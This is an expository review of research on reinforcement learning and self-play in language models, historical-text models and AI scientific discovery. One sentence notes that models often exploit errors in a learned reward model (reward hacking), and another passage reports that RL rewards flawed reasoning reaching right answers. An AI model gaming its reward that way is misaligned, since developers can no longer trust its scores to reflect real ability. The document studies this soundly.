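The case closest to self-play, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote tasks for itself, did worst. The model hit the right difficulty more often than any other agent, but only 5 of those 12 tasks passed the judge. Staying close to the original task was the easiest way to match its difficulty.

With three hours instead of 45 minutes, the best agent, Kimi K3, raised its score from 0.184 to 0.541. Luo and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better judgement of difficulty, which an agent can get only by running the target model on a draft and adjusting the draft. Writing a good task from someone else's records is hard, but agents can do it if they can experiment. Each usable task still cost about $12 and took nearly four hours. The benchmark covered only 24 original tasks, and nobody trained a model on the results, so it's unknown how much a model would learn from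 the new tasks.

Self-play from scratch has produced superhuman ability only where people could write down the rules and the winning condition. Language models start with far more knowledge, but their self-play has usually stalled within a few rounds. A longer experiment in theorem proving could show whether that is a basic limit. One copy of a model would get a proof checker and write all its own problems and targets. A second copy would train with the same amount of computing on a fixed set of human-written problems. If the first kept getting better at new human-written theorems long after the second had levelled off, self-play would be working in mathematics much as it did in Go.

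## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses human-written problems with answers that a program can check, whereas in self-play the model writes its own problems. Training on the human-written problems has taken models from failing most competition maths problems to solving most of them. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

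### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers started from a base model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, setting out its reasoning before the final answer.
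2. A program rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format. It compared answers to maths problems with the known results and ran code against test cases.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for all 16 answers to the same question.
4. Training made above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer $i$ a weight, called its advantage:

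$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each of a model's answers to a question by comparing its reward with the group's average. If only correctness counts and 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

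After 10,400 rounds of training, the model solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew much longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often.

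R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the developers began R1's training by fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples. They used fixed rules to reward reasoning because models often learn to exploit errors in a learned reward model, a problem called reward hacking.

### How AlphaProof got its practice problems

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, relied even more on its own output. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more using a proof checker.

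AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, and people take a long time to write problems in Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that DeepMind had a version of its Gemini language model translate about a million ordinary maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. AlphaProof ended up with some 80 million formal problems. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that a system can try to prove or disprove, so translation errors did less harm than one might expect.

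AlphaProof also practised on variants of especially hard problems before solving them. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the first medal-level result by an AI system.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Neither result shows what the starting model could already do. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks incapable on a single try, but the solution is within its reach. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

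$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. If RL raises its success rate to 90%, the trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the two are nearly equal over 256 attempts because the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. If the base model could never solve the problem, extra attempts wouldn't help it.

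A model trained with RL can even solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many tries. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises the success rate on one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. With one try per problem, the trained model's average is 45% and the base model's is 1%. But the trained model can never average more than 50%, because it never solves the second problem, and the base model overtakes it from 69 tries onwards.

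Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions of the same models trained by RL, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better when each model had one try at a problem. The base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries, and the results for code and images were similar.

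Longer training widened the gap. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model with GRPO and tested it on competition problems it hadn't practised on:

| Training | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, including one it had not solved before.

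Yue and colleagues conclude that RL of this kind works within the limits of the base model. Pretraining determines which answers the model is likely to produce, and most answers very different from those are nonsense and receive no reward.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains why a model can also lose solutions. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has an 85% chance of containing no correct one. When that happens, the model learns nothing from the problem, while updates from other problems can make the rare solution even rarer. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its base on such problems and training it freely on the rest. In a test with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary GRPO lost. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the training method, and developers can correct it.

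By contrast, a model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. But this doesn't show whether R1's ability came from RL or from R1's much larger base model.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. With that many attempts, a base model can raise its pass@k score by guessing the answers to problems it can't solve.

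Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared a 32-billion-weight base model with a version trained by RL on mathematics. They counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. People couldn't check so many solutions, so another language model judged each one several times. The base model caught up, as before, when only the final answer counted. Under the stricter measure, the RL version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

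The advantage didn't extend to every test. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the RL version was no better on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. The judge was a small model distilled from a version of R1, so it may have favoured solutions written in a style like R1's, though Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and read the correct answers their 7-billion-weight base model gave to the hardest AIME problems it solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one properly reasoned solution. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

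Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning before it. Sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning, so rewarding correct answers makes sound reasoning more common on average. But flawed reasoning that happens to give the right answer earns the same reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the model eventually got most of the easier practice questions right nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

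### Whether longer training changes the result

Critics also said that Yue and colleagues had stopped training too early. Their 450 training steps used about 460,000 answers, whereas R1-Zero trained on more than 5 million. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had ended before the models could explore much, and had often covered only one field. In a project called ProRL, they trained a model for longer and reported that it solved some problems the base model had failed even with many attempts. They also acknowledged that pass@k sometimes fell.

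Developers may have to intervene to keep a model improving during a longer training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one run in which the model suddenly got worse at competitive programming when training continued, and others in which it stopped improving. The developers got training going again by resetting the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, and by changing the usual penalty for drift so that it measured drift from the then-current model instead of an earlier one.

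Researchers can now predict some of the returns from longer training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $C$ is the computing power spent on RL, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. The run has made half its total gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The early part of a 100,000-processor-hour run was enough to predict the rest closely. Training methods had different ceilings, and some that did well with little computing power looked worse when their curves were extrapolated to more.

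R1-Zero's RL took about 100,000 processor hours, only 3.75% of the computing power used to pretrain its base model, so developers could have done much more of it. Outside language modelling, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for RL grows predictably with computing power. But curves like these track average performance, which rises in the same way whether a model learns something new or becomes reliable at something it could already do.

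### Combining skills the model already has

A model may know two functions and still be unable to apply one to the result of the other. Suppose one function reverses a string and another moves each letter one place along the alphabet. Applying them in that order to "cat" gives "tac" and then "ubd". In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues used RL to train a language model on combinations of string functions that it already knew individually. They report that it learned to combine functions in new ways, which they consider a new skill.

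*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary maths problems, joining two so that the second depends on the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs were then tested on chains of three problems. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69%, compared with 40% for the same model after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-weight model the scores were 78% and 58%. Training only on the separate skills may be less useful. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills less reliably improves performance on combined tasks.

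Other experiments suggest that RL sometimes can't teach a model to combine skills unless the model has already trained on examples of combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of small algebra problems. When fine-tuning included some two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A model first trained on worked examples of combined functions began RL at about 40% and reached about 50%.

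The most likely explanation is that some of the starting models already combined skills correctly occasionally, so RL had correct attempts to reward. Yuan and colleagues began with a large pretrained model, and nobody knows how many similar combinations its training text contained.

Problems that need a new kind of solution have been harder still. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised accuracy on individual maths skills above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. On problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for combining skills in programming, perhaps because a program can often join two working pieces without a new idea. Like *OMEGA*, it reports almost no success on problems that needed a new type of solution.

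### A model whose training data are fully known

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided the uncertainty about pretraining by generating all the data themselves. They trained a small model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The training data showed only single steps, one after another.

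RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems there wasn't room to write out every step, so the model needed shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model got no direct feedback on which shortcuts were valid.

The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. After RL, the model solved problems from both groups within 16 tries. During training, it first got better at single steps. After about 5,000 rounds, it began to combine them into valid shortcuts, which it then reused on other problems.

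Shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data often showed several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps wasn't enough. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also varies the stages of training separately. On hard problems unlike those in the training data, models given extra training on selected material before RL did 10.8% better than models given RL alone.

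Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their main test on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve step by step, with 16 tries at each problem. Before RL, it rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 tries. In seven of nine cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

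This is the best evidence so far that RL can build a procedure that the base model practically never produces. However, the problems were hard mainly because tokens were limited. With more tokens, the base model might have solved many of them one step at a time, so the experiment is better evidence of RL inventing shorter methods than of RL solving new kinds of problems.

### Why copying correct answers is not the same

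If RL only makes good answers more common, fine-tuning on good answers might have the same effect. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In GeneralPoints, a model has to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. In V-IRL, it navigates city streets.

After training, Chu and colleagues changed the rules so that face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10, and directions were given as left and right instead of compass points. In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. RL still needed some fine-tuning first, because without it the model's output format was too unstable for RL to work.

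The choice of data may explain part of this difference. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, whereas fine-tuning treats every example alike. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to narrow the gap.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned their string-rewriting model on its own correct answers. Its scores rose faster than with RL at first, but soon levelled off. Some of the correct answers contained invalid steps that happened not to affect the final letter, and the fine-tuned model learned to copy those steps too. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, so it made a step less likely if it appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

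### How to tell a new ability from a rare one

Both sides now accept that RL makes a model's rare successes common, that it needs some successes to start from, and that pretraining largely determines which successes occur. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or better exploration might take a model further. Abdulsalam and colleagues say that RL builds procedures from parts the base model already has. Part of the remaining dispute is whether a procedure built this way counts as new.

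Pass@k can't settle this alone, because a base model gives every possible answer some probability. A model that fails 1,024 times might succeed once in 10,000 attempts or once in $10^{30}$. The difference matters because RL can reach a very unlikely solution in stages. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in a million attempts. If RL first trains the model on easier problems that need only one of these steps, it might raise the success rate of each step to 90%, and the model would then solve the three-step problem 73% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems can teach a model to solve problems it previously failed even with many tries.

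Most of the published experiments used models of 32 billion weights or fewer, so larger models may behave differently. Outsiders can't test the base models behind AI companies' new mathematical results, so those results don't settle whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

A better experiment would use a model whose pretraining data are fully known, and a formal language in which each solution can take only a few forms. Researchers would choose problems that require a method missing from the data, and let the base model's answers be as long as necessary. After RL, for each new solution, they would add up the probabilities that the original base model assigned to its possible forms. If the base model would probably have found the solution in as many attempts as RL used in total, RL only made a rare success common. If it would have needed billions of times as many, RL built an ability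 that the base model didn't have in any practical sense.

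## Whether models can go beyond the knowledge of their time

Training a model only on old text is another way to control what it has read. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that managed this would be AGI.

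### What Einstein had to add

Much of the groundwork for general relativity was in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he proposed that the effects of gravity are indistinguishable from those of steady acceleration. Mathematicians had a geometry of curved spaces and a way to calculate in it, and astronomers had measured the drift in Mercury's orbit. A model given all this would still have to propose that matter curves space and time, and then find equations that made the idea work.

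In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't take that step. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them. But Einstein had too few observations to reach those assumptions by induction, and he couldn't deduce them because they were his premises. Zahavy concludes that AI systems need a model of the physical world in which they can run something like Einstein's thought experiments.

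He makes a good case that general relativity didn't come from fitting a curve to measurements, but it doesn't follow that a text-trained model can only do the equivalent of curve fitting. Old books and journals contain many passages in which people propose explanations. A model that learns to predict these passages may learn something about how to propose an explanation, though only an experiment can show how much.

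### Models that stop in 1900 and 1930

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the experiment with GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights that learned from text written before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*, describes how Hla told the model about phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, to see whether it would arrive at quantum theory or relativity. In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books.

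The near miss is weak evidence of discovery, because only someone who already knew about light quanta could have picked that sentence out of the failures. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which dates from after the model's cutoff. The prompt therefore supplied part of the step that Zahavy considers hardest, and the model still didn't arrive at general relativity.

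In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. No digital computer existed then, so they tested whether Talkie could learn to program from examples. They put a few working Python functions in its input, asked it for a different function, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem.

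Talkie solved some of these problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the input contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions, although in 100 attempts it could easily have changed that one character by chance. Models trained on old text improved slowly on the test as their size increased. Models of the same design trained on the web did far better, but their training data included a lot of code, so the gap doesn't measure an ability to go beyond the training data.

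The team also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computing. The two did about equally well at basic language understanding and numeracy, but the twin did better on knowledge. Removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from poorly transcribed scans. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

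### Leaked text and small models

A model trained on old text might seem to make a discovery because some later text slipped into its training data. Talkie's output includes facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, all of which came after 1930. Software that transcribes scans can also insert modern facts that aren't in the original. Later training can introduce modern knowledge too. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to grade Talkie's answers and another to chat with it, and modern models wrote the answers used to train GPT-1900 to follow instructions.

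Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to prevent leaks. They trained TypewriterLM, with 7.2 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. When they trained it to answer questions, they allowed only answers made up of words from a historical passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Then they asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. Under the looser of two marking schemes, no model was right about more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff.

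Even so, TypewriterLM contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals and other series that began before 1913. The library catalogue listed the year each series started, so later volumes passed the filter. The low rate is also weaker evidence of clean training data than it appears, because the models recall little even of the earlier texts they were meant to be trained on. TypewriterLM correctly described and dated at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and Talkie 34.5%. A model with such poor recall may have been trained on many later texts that the test didn't detect.

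GPT-1900's small size can explain why it failed, but leaks can't, because they could only have made these models look better. Luo and colleagues gave historical and modern models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
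| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions put the older models at a disadvantage because they use modern English and may depend on later science. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, of common sense, in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM each gained nearly 4 points. A similar gain on the science questions would still leave GPT-1900 with a low score. It got little more than a third of the easier questions right and did no better than guessing on the harder ones. A model that weak at school science was unlikely to find quantum theory, so its failure is almost no evidence of what a capable model could find.

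Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a larger model about as good as the original ChatGPT. K2-Horizon, a current open model, was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Talkie also never had the kind of RL that made DeepSeek's base model strong at mathematics. Its makers used feedback from another model only to improve its conversation. A fair comparison with today's systems would need both more text and practice on problems with checkable answers.

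### Whether a small model can discover zero

Some researchers avoid the problem of old books by leaving one idea out of a model's training. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) leaves out zero. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than the ones they already have, because they would first have to use those concepts to state the new one as a hypothesis. The psychologist Susan Carey thinks people get round this by using a symbol before they fully understand it. Children recite number words before they know what the words mean, and the Babylonians had a sign that distinguished 3,601 from 61 long before anyone treated zero as a number.

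Zeng and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The sums never contained zero as a number, though "0" appeared as the last digit of answers like 10. They had first trained one of the models to predict English text with digits and mathematical symbols removed. They tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

None of the models learned to solve these, no matter how long they were trained. Two open models with about a billion weights also failed. But when Zeng and colleagues added 64 sums involving zero to the training data, the model trained on English got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. The model not trained on English needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. This is modest support for Carey, since training on language helped the model learn a new symbol even though the text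 contained no arithmetic in symbols.

The test is harder than it looks. In the training data, "0" always followed another digit, so the models were trained to give it almost no probability at the start of an answer. Working out 2 + 6 + 0 requires knowing what "0" means on its own, a convention for which numbers like 10 give only weak evidence. A person who had never seen the symbol might be stuck too. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps. The experiment shows that small networks don't extend arithmetic to zero by themselves, but a larger model that could write out its reasoning might do better.

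### Facts that appear only once

Other discoveries don't need a new concept. A chemist who finds a new compound of known elements, for example, adds a fact of a familiar kind. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies what makes a model good at such discoveries.

Their theory starts from a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a training set, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A model whose probabilities match its data should therefore make more statements it has never read, some of which will be true and others hallucinations.

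Let $\mu$ be the share of training examples that appear only once, and $D$ the probability that the model states something both new and true. If the model is well calibrated and has plenty of data, then roughly

$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\mu \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta\,\mu$$

Here each plausible new statement is true with probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\rho$ is the share of the model's new statements that aren't plausible. With $\mu = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.4$, between 3.6% and 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries. If half of the plausible new statements are true, the model makes one plausible mistake for every discovery.

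To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on entries from the November 2024 version of a materials database. They then asked for materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' original training data ended. The models had to give each material's exact formula from its elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal with its composition hidden. For example, given hydrogen and oxygen, a model would have to choose between H₂O and H₂O₂. The team varied how many combinations of elements appeared only once in training.

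The more there were, the more new materials the models found. The same was true when the models proposed DNA changes to produce a given level of gene activity. The effect remained when every training set covered the same number of element combinations, so variety alone doesn't explain it. In a further test on unseen entries from the older database, hallucinations rose along with discoveries. Training several times on the same data removed the pattern, perhaps because the models began to memorise.

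Part of the training used reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model whose own training data may have covered the newer materials, but the pattern had appeared before that stage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can state facts nobody had recorded when its training data ended. However, its training data contained thousands of facts of the same kind, and the researchers had already chosen the elements.

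### What current systems have discovered

Current systems have made discoveries that no researcher had supplied to them. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to edit computer programs. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and later prompts include the best ones so the model can improve them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.

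AlphaEvolve's language model learned to program from text, and its weights didn't change during the search. Information about which programs were better came from their scores, so the discovery came from trial and error guided by what the model had read. Hassabis told CMSWire that AlphaEvolve was an attempt to discover new knowledge by combining language models with evolutionary methods, and that something beyond existing methods may be needed.

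In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a certain measure of how a function made of polynomials stretches space is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can undo the function. Checking an explicit counterexample only requires calculating that measure and finding two different inputs with the same output. A person suggested the problem, and algebra can confirm the answer however the model found it.

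Long proofs are harder to check. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention a construction from OpenAI in which the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, break down in finite time. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model behind that claim. Many include proofs in Lean, a proof checker, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its formal definitions, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. While the model remains unreleased, outsiders can't test how much text, RL and search each contributed to its results.

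### When a combination becomes a new concept

In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he doesn't compare it to Einstein's leap. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis similarly thinks that solving a conjecture isn't enough, and that an AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own.

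The line between combining ideas and forming new ones is blurry, since general relativity also combined existing ideas. It was more than a combination because one new principle replaced several separate explanations and led to predictions nobody had thought to test. Newton's law of gravitation did the same. Johannes Kepler's rules described the planets' orbits, but Newton's law also covered the tides and falling apples.

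Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, to test whether it could recover the law from the orbits. The model learned something about the orbits, but it arrived at a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. It was trained on far more orbits than Kepler studied, so it didn't fail for lack of data. Training a model only to predict doesn't particularly favor one law over many. Mullainathan proposes that researchers judge such systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how well they predict.

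That experiment used a model trained on orbits. A language model has also read what physicists say about simplicity, and could look for a single law because they did. Hassabis's test could show whether this would be enough, if the model were capable enough to take it. To check that, researchers could first give a model trained on text up to 1911 a textbook on general relativity and an exam. If it failed, it would be too weak for the test to mean anything. If it passed, they could give fresh copies only the older physics and the unexplained observations, and have physicists judge every answer, not just the promising ones. Some of the copies would first train by RL on problems that scientists had solved before 1911. If only those copies found the theory, and nobody could trace it to a leak, then practicing discovery would have taught them something that reading about it did not.

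## Whether learning from experience can itself be learned from text

People can use what they discover to make further discoveries that were out of reach before. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in March 2026 that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. He claims that lasting learning has to come from an algorithm that changes a network's weights. He doesn't conclude that language models are weak, or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

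### Why a copy of a learner might not learn

Byrnes starts from systems that clearly learn from experience, such as AlphaZero and the human brain. Twenty years in a career change how a person thinks, and Byrnes says no collection of notes would let a fifteen-year-old skip those years. He complains that people often treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information, and so propose longer inputs or better notes.

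Byrnes then imagines training a transformer to imitate a learner. The learner is a deep Q-network, the kind of program DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari games. It starts by playing Breakout at random and improves by reinforcement learning, while the transformer learns to predict its moves over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't keep improving over the next 10 million moves and find strategies that weren't in its training data.

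The Q-network improves because training keeps changing its weights. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing an input. An ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program would eventually find the learning algorithm and run it. But training a transformer only searches among the calculations it can do in a pass through its layers.

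One reader of the essay made this limit more exact. If every update depends on the previous one's result, a network with 100 layers can make at most about 100 updates in a single pass, however long its input is. Byrnes accepts that a model might imitate what people learn in a minute. He also thinks a model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory. But he doubts that it can imitate the month of study itself in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

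### A model that has never met a matrix

Suppose developers remove everything about linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes predicts that the model would be unable to answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or to develop the subject further. The books explain each new term using others that are just as new to the model. To understand eigenvectors, for example, it would need to know what happens when a matrix multiplies a vector. A student who studies for weeks can understand a page in the fourth week that meant nothing to her in the first, because her brain changes as she learns. The model has only one pass through its layers to get from the same page to a useful next token.

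One reader replied that the model can write notes. Each token it writes re-enters at the first layer, so a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can pass through a million layers in sequence. It also stores activations from earlier tokens and uses them later, so they can partly substitute for updated weights. After working out what a matrix is, the model could write a clear explanation that its early layers would process quickly from then on. RL could train it to write explanations that suit it, and to try another when one isn't helping.

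Byrnes answered that such notes are just more text for the model to understand, and it reads them with the same weights it had when it couldn't understand the textbooks. He argued that if the student could send her finished notebook back to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

Writing notes is a narrow way to pass on understanding. A model's early layers can use what its later layers worked out for previous tokens only through the tokens it wrote, and a token carries far less information than the activations that produced it. So the dispute is over whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass. A teacher might describe a matrix as a rule for stretching and turning arrows, and an eigenvector as an arrow that the rule stretches without turning. A model that knew some geometry would already have those ideas. But nobody knows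 whether every new concept can be explained this way, or whether a model could find such an explanation unaided. The reader who defended notes agreed that current models are bad at this and that RL is an inefficient way to teach it.

Nobody has run the experiment, so Byrnes points to indirect evidence. Developers spend billions of dollars on training data, and models have more trouble with unusual private code than with familiar kinds of task. The Kalamang experiments provide similar evidence, since models used the grammar book's examples but got little from its explanations. All of this evidence also fits the weaker claim that models learn less from their input than from training.

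### Copying a learner's history

DeepMind had already tried a small version of the Breakout experiment. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded the whole training of RL agents on many related tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions. The loss is the one used in behaviour cloning, except that the model also sees the past:

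$$L = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the agent's current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of its observations, actions and rewards over several attempts. Later attempts in these histories tend to be better than earlier ones, so a model that predicts the histories well has to predict improvement.

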